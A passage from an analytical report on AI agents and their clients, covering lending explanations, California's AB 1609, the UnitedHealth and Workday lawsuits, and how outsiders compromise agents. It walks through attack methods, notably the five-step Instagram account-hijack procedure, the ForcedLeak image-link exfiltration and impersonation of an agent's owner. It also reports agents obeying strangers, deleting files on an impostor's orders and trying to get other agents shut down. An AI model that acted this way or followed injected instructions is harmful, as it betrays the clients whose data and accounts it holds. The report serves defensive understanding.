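| Income | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| Time at address | 12 | 15 | 3 |

### Could an agent write the reasons itself?

An agent that assesses bank statements and letters doesn't assign points that a lender could subtract to find the reasons for a decision. If the lender asks for a notice, the agent can still write one in the right form, with four specific and plausible reasons.

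However, both the American and European standards require the true reasons, and models often omit something that changed their answer from their written reasoning. If an agent refused a loan because of an employee's old note, a notice citing only the applicant's income would breach Regulation B, even if it sounded sensible. It would also fail the European test, because it would misstate the principles the lender actually applied.

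A lender can avoid much of this problem by keeping the scorecard. The agent collects the documents and passes on the figures it extracts, and the reasons in the notice come from the scorecard's points. If the agent misreads a payslip, the notice will still be wrong, but the applicant can spot the mistake if the lender includes the figure.

If the agent makes the decision, the lender can look for the reasons as an auditor would, by rerunning the application many times with one fact changed at a time. Suppose the agent approves the application in 20 of 100 runs with the applicant's real details, in 27 of 100 with a higher income, and in 85 of 100 with no missed payments. Missed payments are a well-supported reason, but the income result is doubtful because a gap of 7 percentage points could easily be chance. These results are close to the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested, because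 they show how different data would have changed the outcome.

Testing a decision by changing one fact at a time can miss reasons that overlap. If the agent refuses anyone with missed payments or high debt, it will still refuse an applicant with both when the lender changes only one of those facts. Neither test will show an effect, although both facts matter, so the lender also has to change both at once.

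The 20 approvals with her real details mean that one in five identical applications would succeed, so her refusal was partly bad luck. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings concerned credit scores and don't address a system that gives different answers to the same application. "You might have been approved on another attempt" would be an honest explanation, but the applicant might then ask why the lender uses such a system.

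The agent's own reasons are therefore useful as a first draft or a list of facts to test. A lender that sends them out unchecked has no good evidence that they are true.

### Reaching a person in California

Someone stuck in a chat with an agent may most urgently need to talk to a person. In an analysis, the California Assembly calls the endless loop of automated replies "chatbot purgatory" and considers it especially harmful to people with disputed debts, legal problems or questions about health care. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the state's response, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

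The text of the law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally, and protects customers who live in California. Such a business may not present its chatbot as human. It must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. During regular business hours, customers must be able to ask for a human representative in ordinary words or through a menu. The business then has to make a good-faith effort to meet these limits:

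| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| After the request | A representative within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Pharmacies | May return the call within one business hour instead |
| Each wait after the customer reaches a representative | 15 minutes |
| All waiting and transfers together | One hour |

The 15-minute limit doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. Businesses are also excused during emergencies, computer outages and other events beyond their control. The law exempts phone and water services that comply with the state's utility rules, lines that serve only other businesses, and services with a free option.

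Two further exemptions seem inconsistent with the Assembly's concerns. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, billing or insurance. Credit reporting agencies are also exempt, though someone refused a loan may need to contact one about an error in her file. Banks and health insurers above the revenue threshold have no blanket exemption.

In a May letter, a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, complained that nobody knew how the Attorney General would measure a good-faith effort under an earlier version of the law. The final text accepts "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, which is still open to dispute. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who waits three hours can complain to them but can't sue under it. Penalties are at most $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000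 for each later one, but the text leaves it unclear whether every neglected customer counts as a separate violation.

AB 1609 does not require the representative to have the power to change a decision, so she may only be able to repeat the agent's refusal. The law also concerns the sale and delivery of goods and services, so it offers little to a rejected job applicant. A narrower Californian law offers a stronger remedy. AB 578, in force since 1 January 2026, gives customers of food-delivery platforms both a human representative and a full refund to their original payment method when an order goes wrong, according to *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* (Morehouse, 2026).

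### The UnitedHealth case

Two American lawsuits test how far people can get when they contest a decision in court. One concerns UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care. In the other, the main tool is Workday's, which rates how well an applicant's skills match a job. Neither case is about an AI agent that takes a series of actions with tools, but the people suing face two obstacles that an agent's clients would also face. The company can answer that a person made the decision, and it holds nearly all the records that could prove otherwise.

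Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) how nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

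The families of Lokken and another patient sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its contracts and let the tool override doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue.

The widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. According to the complaint, patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If those figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials would never be appealed, so we can't tell from these figures how many were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials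 is probably below 90%. Some reversals may also have resulted from new medical evidence rather than an error in the original denial.

The low appeal rate is a problem whatever the true error rate is. Across all private Medicare plans, which cover mainly older Americans, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, Potter reports. Around 2.8 million denials went unchallenged, counting all denials whether or not an algorithm was involved. A right to contest a decision protects only people with the time, health and knowledge to use it, and a patient who has just left hospital may have none of these.

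Potter also reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projections, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a single 19-day stay, 1% would be less than five hours. If this report is accurate, employees had little freedom to depart from the projections even when they formally made the decision. The evidence comes from 2023 reporting by the health news site STAT, which drew on internal documents, not from disclosure in the lawsuit.

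Substantial disclosure began only this year. On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted all or part of the families' requests in six of seven categories in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth has to disclose how the algorithm works, what it was for, and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgment, HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports. The company then obtained an extension to 29 April to hand over tens of thousands of documents covering almost a decade, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*.

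Those orders give the families' lawyers access to the documents but do not settle what the documents prove. The case was still in its evidence stage in September, when the *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the families until 14 October to name their experts. Nearly three years after the suit began, no court had decided whether the denials were lawful.

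### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in February 2023. He and the people who later joined him allege that its AI tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, disabled people and people over 40. Some rejections arrived within hours, which the plaintiffs see as a sign of automated screening, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). A quick rejection is weak evidence of AI, though, because a simple form can reject anyone who answers that they have no work permit.

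In 2024, the court rejected the intentional discrimination claim but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed. Disparate impact claims concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The court found it plausible that Workday's software took part in employers' decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. Workday had argued that it does not recommend candidates. Judge Rita Lin pointed to the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She also reasoned that a tool can take part in a decision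 without rejecting anyone automatically. An agent that prepares a shortlist for a recruiter would raise the same issue.

Later rulings have kept the case going without deciding it. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, by the employment lawyer Bussing, argues that an order of 6 March 2026 changed little. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of classes of applicants.

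Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings that Workday made in reply on 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but each has to show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. Of the roughly 600 employers that the plaintiffs' declarations cover, only 112 had switched on one of the disputed features. Applicants reported rejection or silence both from these employers and from those that had not switched on the features, which Workday treats as a sign that its tools made no difference.

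That argument is weaker than it looks, because almost every applicant gets some rejections from any employer. The useful comparison is how often each group rejected older applicants relative to younger ones with similar qualifications. The data disclosed so far don't allow that comparison directly, because they don't include applicants' ages. Workday also notes that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

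Mobley's record can't settle the matter either. According to testimony that the plaintiffs cite, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But chances differ greatly from job to job and from person to person, and among so many applicants, even rare runs of rejections will happen to thousands.

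An applicant could not collect the missing evidence alone, because she sees only her own rejections. Employers know which features they used, and Workday holds much of the data on how the tools rated people. On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin will hear the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of classes and Workday's motion to break up the age collective. If Workday's motion succeeds, each person who joined the collective will have to pursue her age claim individually and first prove that the software rated her.

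## How can an outsider turn an agent against the clients it serves?

An outsider can get an agent's model to act on text the outsider wrote, or bypass the model using a stolen key or a flaw in the surrounding software. Either way, the outsider can then use the access the deployer gave the agent for serving clients.

### Instructions and data in one text

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of text. For the online shop's agent, that includes the standing instructions, the refund policy, the customer's complaint and the results of database queries. The harness marks the source of each part, and developers train models to give the deployer's instructions priority. This training makes a model more likely to follow those instructions but can't guarantee it, because the model has no separate channel for commands and generates its output from the whole text.

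Prompt injection takes advantage of this. Databases once had a similar weakness. If a website pasted a visitor's name into a database command, the database would run any command the visitor typed into the name field. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models.

An agent can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads, because handling some of them is its job. Suppliers send invoices requesting payment into a certain account by a certain date, and customers email to ask for refunds. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what that person is entitled to ask for, and the agent often can't tell either from the text alone.

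*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker types instructions into the conversation with the agent. In the indirect form, the attacker puts them into a web page, email or document that the agent reads later. The indirect form is harder for a client to notice, and she may set it off herself by asking her agent to summarise an ordinary-looking document.

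### The confused deputy

An agent that falls for such an attack is a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the person asking and mistakenly uses it for that person. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns written code into software a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept statistics on its own use. The folder also held the company's billing records. A user told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to detect that it was using its own permission to carry out the user's request.

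A help-desk agent is in the same position if it can reset any customer's password and takes requests from anyone who opens the chat. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and advised organisations to assume, when designing their systems, that some attacks will succeed.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

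Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, says an agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose an accountancy firm's agent can open clients' tax files, read incoming email and send replies. A stranger emails the firm a message that instructs the agent to reply with a client's tax file. If the agent follows the instructions, the stranger gets the file. Removing any one of the three abilities would prevent this theft. Without access to the files, the agent would have no tax file to send. If it read only text from employees, it would never see the stranger's instructions. If it couldn't send anything outside the firm, the stranger wouldn't receive the file.

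The way out for stolen data is the easiest of the three to overlook. An agent that can't send email may still be able to fetch web pages, and the address of a page can carry data to whoever runs the site. If the agent's answer includes an image link, the reader's software may fetch the image automatically, which sends out any stolen data the model put in the link's address.

Willison's rule covers data theft, but an agent with tools can do harm without leaking anything. To redirect a payment with instructions hidden in an invoice, an attacker needs only an agent that reads the invoice and can send payments. The rule is also hard for a customer-service agent to satisfy, because it reads customers' records, reads whatever the public writes, and replies. If the caller is the attacker, the agent's reply can give them the data directly.

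### Routes into an agent

| Route | What the outsider does | Does it depend on misleading the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Asks the agent for something the outsider has no right to | Usually |
| Hidden instructions | Puts instructions into a form, web page or document that the agent will read | Yes |
| Poisoned memory | Gets a false note into what the agent saves for later sessions | Yes, but only once |
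| Stolen credentials | Takes the keys with which the agent reaches clients' data | No |
| Platform flaw | Uses a fault in the software around the model | No |

The oldest way is to persuade it. In late 2023, a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got the dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. The chatbot could only write text, and the dealer never handed over the car.

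Poisoned memory is a risk because many agents now save notes between sessions. A stranger might send a broker's agent a document that leads it to record, falsely, that its client has approved transfers to a certain account. When the agent reads the note in a new session a month later, the approval appears to have come from the client, and the agent no longer has the document in view. An investigator would have to search weeks of records of the agent's activity to find the cause of the transfer.

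Some ordinary businesses have already tried this. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were hiding prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a visitor clicked, her AI assistant received an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days. They counted attempts, though, and did not show how often an assistant later gave biased advice.

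### The Instagram takeovers

The largest known case of outsiders using a support agent against the people it served happened at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, the company announced the wide release of an AI support assistant that could resolve account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). The assistant could report scams, manage privacy settings and reset passwords, and typically responded in under five seconds. At first, it helped people who were locked out of their accounts only in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

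The assistant addressed the slow recovery of locked Instagram accounts, which could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog that KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes.

From 17 April to 31 May, outsiders may have been able to reset passwords and enter accounts through the recovery system, according to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), which the company sent to affected users. A video that hackers posted on the messaging service Telegram shows how the method worked:

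1. The attacker chose an account and connected through a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, so that the request seemed to come from near the owner's home.
2. The attacker started a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. The attacker asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account.
4. The system sent a one-time code to the new address, and the attacker entered the code in the chat.
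5. The assistant offered a password reset, and the attacker set a new password.

The attacker never needed access to the owner's mailbox. *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the news site TechCrunch confirmed the code had arrived in the mailbox shown in the video. Receiving the code proved only that the attacker controlled the new mailbox, not that they owned the account.

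The disguised location probably mattered. In its March announcement, Meta had described a separate AI system that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. A VPN removes the first of those signs. Meta found the vulnerability on 31 May, the same day that instructions began to spread on Telegram, so it had gone unfixed for more than six weeks.

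### How many accounts, and what their owners lost

Meta told Maine's attorney general that the incident affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. That total is better understood as a maximum, although this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives it as "at least" that number. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how the company counted 37 people in that state. Meta included users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the figure an upper bound because some of those logins may have been by the real owners. The national total presumably comes from the same method.

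Anyone who got in could have seen the owner's email address, phone number, date of birth and private messages. If the Instagram account was connected to Facebook or Threads, the attacker may have reached those accounts too. Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, outsiders had accessed. The private messages also belonged in part to the people who exchanged them with the owner, whom Meta did not include in its count.

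Some attackers wanted publicity. Somebody used the account of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member, John Bentivegna, and the dormant account of the Obama White House to post pro-Iranian images. Meta confirmed that the White House account had been hacked but disputed that the hacker used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

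Other hackers wanted the usernames themselves, because collectors pay for short names and common words. The hackers advertised stolen usernames on Telegram and claimed the names they had taken could be resold for a total of more than half a million dollars, KrebsOnSecurity reports. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* adds that a single username can sell for a six-figure sum. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and no published figures show how many usernames changed hands or how many owners got theirs back.

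Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that she recovered her account in about five to ten minutes, according to Inside Retail's version of the story, but she was better equipped to do so than most people. Other victims said they had no way to reach a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the attacks. If the agent is also the only support channel, an owner who loses her account through it has to ask the same system for help.

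### Meta's response

Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, and that it cancelled the reset links the tool had created. It made all potentially affected accounts pass a security check before anyone could use them, and told their owners to choose new passwords. It also began to review similar recovery systems on its other services. It had fixed the bug by the time of the 12 June notice to users.

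Reports of stolen accounts continued for a short time. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, wrote on Monday 1 June that the problem was already fixed. On Tuesday, more users reported losing access, and members of the Telegram groups said the method still worked, according to The Next Web, which cited TechCrunch. If Meta had switched the tool off on Sunday, the new victims may have been slow to notice an earlier takeover, or lost their accounts in some other way. The hackers were selling stolen names and may have wanted buyers to think that more were coming. The fix may also have been incomplete.

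Most accounts with two-factor authentication seem to have escaped. Meta's letter and the hackers both contradict early coverage in The Decoder, which said the attack bypassed this protection entirely. The hackers said their method failed against such accounts, and their statement is somewhat credible because it made their method look less powerful.

### A persuaded model or a missing check?

Most early coverage described hackers who had talked a too easily persuaded chatbot into giving up accounts. Experts who spoke to Reuters linked the case to prompt injection. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, compared it to fraudsters talking human support staff into granting access.

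Meta gives a different explanation in its letter. It says the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in a "separate code path" meant the system did not check whether the email address in the request matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent reset links to unknown addresses instead of refusing.

The public evidence fits the missing-check explanation much better. The attackers' request was short and polite, and it did not try to override the assistant's instructions. An owner who had lost access to her old mailbox might have written the same sentence, and Meta built the tool for people like her. No model could have told her from an impostor by the words alone, and a more suspicious model would have refused her as well as the attackers. If the system had compared the addresses, the model could not have sent a link to the attacker's mailbox, even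 if it believed the attacker's story.

Willison (2026) reached a similar view on the day the story broke. He thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection and that the mistake was connecting a support bot to a process that could hand over an account in one step. Brian Westnedge, of the security firm Red Sift, told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

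Meta's version is still too generous to the company, because a user deals with one recovery service and it makes no difference to her which part of the code was supposed to protect her account. Meta let an agent start password resets and relied on a check elsewhere that did not work. It probably would have found the problem before launch by testing whether someone could have a link sent to an unknown address.

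The assistant may also have made the flaw easier to find and use, since anyone who could write a sentence could try it. Only Meta's records could show whether the model played a larger part, and Meta has published neither the conversations nor the code. Persuasion would be more to blame if the assistant had often refused plain requests but complied with cleverer ones, and not to blame at all if an ordinary web form connected to the same code would also have sent the links.

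### ForcedLeak

The ForcedLeak attack, by contrast, did depend on misleading the model. The security firm Noma found the flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, and disclosed it in September 2025. Salesforce's customers are businesses that use its software to keep records on their own customers and prospects.

Many companies have a public web form where anyone interested in a product can leave a name, an email address and a description of what they want. An attacker could put instructions for the agent in the description. The agent read the description, along with the rest of the record, only when an employee asked it to process the enquiry, perhaps days later. It then collected other prospects' contact details and added an image link to its answer. The image's address contained the details, so the employee's browser sent them outside the company when it fetched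 the image.

Salesforce guarded against this last step by letting its software load content only from a list of approved web domains, but one domain on the list had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for about $5. The attack then had all three parts of Willison's combination: the customer records, the stranger's text in the form, and a route to a server that the researchers controlled.

Noma told Salesforce about the flaw in July, and in September Salesforce began enforcing a stricter list of trusted addresses for its agents. The researchers demonstrated the theft in a test environment. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw or that any client lost data.

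### BodySnatcher

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software for IT support, staff requests and customer service. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security firm AppOmni, found a flaw in it that let an outsider who knew only someone's email address act as that person, without having to trick the model. He called it BodySnatcher and published the details in January 2026.

Two weaknesses in ServiceNow's software together let an outsider pose as an administrator. ServiceNow let outside chat services pass messages to its virtual agent if they presented a secret key, but the key was the same for every customer. The software then matched each message to a user account by email address, without asking for a password or a second proof of identity. The outsider could then have one of ServiceNow's AI agents carry out a task with the administrator's rights. In Costello's demonstration, the agent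 created a new account with full control of the system.

The agent obeyed someone the platform had identified as an administrator, so training it against prompt injection would not have helped. As in Meta's case, the platform accepted an email address as proof of identity. But ServiceNow fixed its hosted systems in October 2025, about a week after Costello reported the flaw and well before he published it. The company knew of no attack that had used the flaw, so here too a researcher showed only that clients could have been harmed.

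### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Attackers have stolen data through Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential buyers and connected it to their Salesforce records so that it could save information from those conversations. The connection relied on access tokens, long strings of characters that let one program into another without a password.

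Attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and eventually obtained the tokens of Drift's customers. From 8 to 18 August 2025, they used the tokens to copy records from Salesforce databases. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys that would give them access to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

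The internet company Cloudflare was among the victims. The attackers copied the text of its customers' support requests, and Cloudflare advised customers to treat any password or key they had sent to its support staff as stolen. It also found 104 of its own tokens in the data and replaced them all, though it had seen no sign of misuse. Cloudflare's customers were harmed through a chat agent they had probably never used, made by a company they may never have heard of.

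The same theft could have happened with any program that held the same tokens, since it did not require any interaction with Drift's model. The case is still relevant to agents because they need this kind of access to be useful. The more customer databases a vendor's agent can reach, the more a thief gains by breaking into that vendor.

| Case | Did the attack depend on misleading the model? | Known harm to clients |
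|---|---|---|
| Meta's support assistant | Probably not | Up to 20,225 accounts taken over |
| ForcedLeak | Yes | None known; researchers' demonstration |
| BodySnatcher | No | None known; researcher's demonstration |
| Salesloft Drift | No | Data stolen from hundreds of organisations |

In both cases with known victims, ordinary security failures were the main cause of the harm. But four cases are too few to show that prompt injection is the smaller danger. They may also not be typical, since an owner notices when she can't log in but may never learn that an agent sent her details to a stranger along with an otherwise normal answer.

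### Attacks by customers

Zhang measured how often customers can talk service agents into breaking the rules. Zhang's benchmark covers ten kinds of service, including an airline, a hotel and a bank. In each of its 100 scripts, a customer tries to get something the policy doesn't allow, such as an undeserved refund. Five models each wrote one reply to every script. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored all the replies from 0 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

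| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

These rates are adjusted for differences between the services and between the judges. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older, so a newer model isn't always harder to manipulate.

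The type of service mattered more than the model. About 56% of attacks on the airline agent succeeded, compared with 28% at the hotel, 13% to 17% at the bank, car dealer and shopping hotline, and 2% to 6% at the healthcare portal, housing service and second-hand marketplace. The 100 scripts were spread over ten services, so each figure rests on only about ten scripts, and different scripts might have changed the ranking.

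The most effective technique was to split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and have the model put them together, which worked 26% of the time. Open attempts to override the agent's instructions worked least often, about 10% of the time, perhaps because developers have trained models hardest against them.

The agents had no tools, so a "success" meant that an agent promised or agreed to something in text. A real airline's payment system might have blocked the refund. But each attacker had only one message, while a real customer can keep arguing. Both judges also scored their own replies, which could have biased the results, but the ranking of techniques was the same with either judge.

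The benchmark also measures a somewhat different danger from the one at Meta. Here the customer cheats the deployer, and other clients are harmed only indirectly, through higher prices or stricter rules. The rates measure how readily a model gives in to pressure, so they can't be used to estimate how often an impostor would get into another client's account.

### Instructions hidden in documents

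*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a paper from March 2026, describes the largest test of indirect injection, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that agents would read. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

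A low attack success rate per attempt offers limited protection when attackers can try again. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from the security firm Gray Swan that accounted for repeated attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 87.8% | 92.0% |

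A single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 about nine times as often here as in the competition. This is at least partly because Gray Swan used only attacks it already knew to be strong, while the competition counted every participant's failures. An attack success rate therefore means little without a description of the attackers.

The table also shows that the attempts were not independent. If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.953<sup>10</sup>), close to the measured 33.6%. At least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the measured figure is 63%. Some situations must have been much harder to exploit than others.

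Even a 0.5% success rate can be too high when an agent reads a lot of outside text. If attackers planted instructions in 1,000 of the documents that an insurer's agent read in a year, about five of those attacks would work at that rate. The tests used models from 2025 that developers have since replaced, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 resist such attacks.

### Agents that obey strangers

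In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had 20 AI researchers try to make a group of running agents misbehave over two weeks, whereas benchmarks use prepared attacks on short tasks. Six agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four used Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own email account, storage and place in a group chat. An owner set up and controlled each agent, but other people could also write to it.

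Agents repeatedly followed requests from people other than their owners, including requests to run commands and hand over information from emails. One agent refused to give someone a social security number contained in a message, but when the same person asked it to forward the whole message, it did so without removing the number.

A display name, like an email address typed into Meta's chat, doesn't prove a person's authority. Another researcher changed the display name on a chat account to match that of an agent's owner. In the existing conversation, the agent detected that the account was different. But in a new private channel, it accepted the impostor as its owner and followed instructions to delete its own files and change who controlled it.

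A stranger also used one agent's memory to influence it, by persuading it to keep a set of rules in an online document that the stranger could edit and to save the link in its notes. The stranger later added new rules, and the agent acted on them, for example by trying to get other agents to shut down. OpenClaw lets agents change their own instruction files, so a deception can keep affecting an agent after the conversation ends.

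The setup made attacks easier than they should be in a well-run business. The agents could run any command on their machines, and some had administrator rights. Shapira and colleagues placed no restrictions on the tools. They present the 11 cases as examples of what can go wrong, since one case is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and they give no failure rate. In five other cases the agents resisted, for instance by refusing to help forge emails and rejecting an attempt at social engineering.

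These agents were personal assistants, so their owners were also their clients. A company's service agent has a harder task because nearly everyone who writes to it is a stranger. It has to find out which client is writing and what that client may ask for, since it can't protect clients by obeying only its owner.

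## Does human review catch the failures?

In recent experiments, people checking AI output caught between about 30% and 80% of the errors researchers had planted, depending partly on how easy the errors were to see. They also rejected some correct output, which can cancel much of the benefit of review when an agent is usually right.

### What a reviewer needs

An employee at a lender who checks an agent's decision to refuse a loan needs time to read the application and access to the bank statements themselves, because the agent's summary may repeat its misreading of them. She has to know the lending rules well enough to notice a wrong decision, and she needs the authority to approve the loan. She also needs a reason to disagree, because agreeing will be easier if her manager counts only the files she closes or asks for an explanation only when she overrules the agent.

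Many reviewers lack at least one of these. UnitedHealth's staff, for example, reportedly had little real authority to depart from nH Predict's projections. People who review coding agents' actions often lack information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about how agents handle files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 31 of these, the approval request showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session.

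### Cigna's rapid denials

At the American health insurer Cigna, the reviewers lacked time. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. If they didn't match, a company doctor could deny the claim as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

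Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX matched codes without using AI, sped up payment for routine tests, and did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still be billed for tests they had already had. Cigna's point about AI also does little to help its case, because the weakness was in the human review. A doctor had signed every denial, so on paper a person had made each decision.

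### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, in which people follow wrong advice or overlook problems that the system doesn't flag. For example, a loan reviewer might confirm an agent's wrongful refusal, or miss a forged payslip because the agent didn't flag it.

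Long runs of correct output probably make reviewers more likely to miss errors. If an agent is right 98% of the time, its reviewer reads 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, and checking starts to seem pointless. Rarity alone also makes errors harder to find. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

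*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

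That experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can mislead professionals, but it can't show how much the ten correct ones contributed. Experience doesn't always protect reviewers. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which more experienced recruiters did worse than beginners when both had a high-quality AI, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel". In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests.

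### Experiments with planted errors

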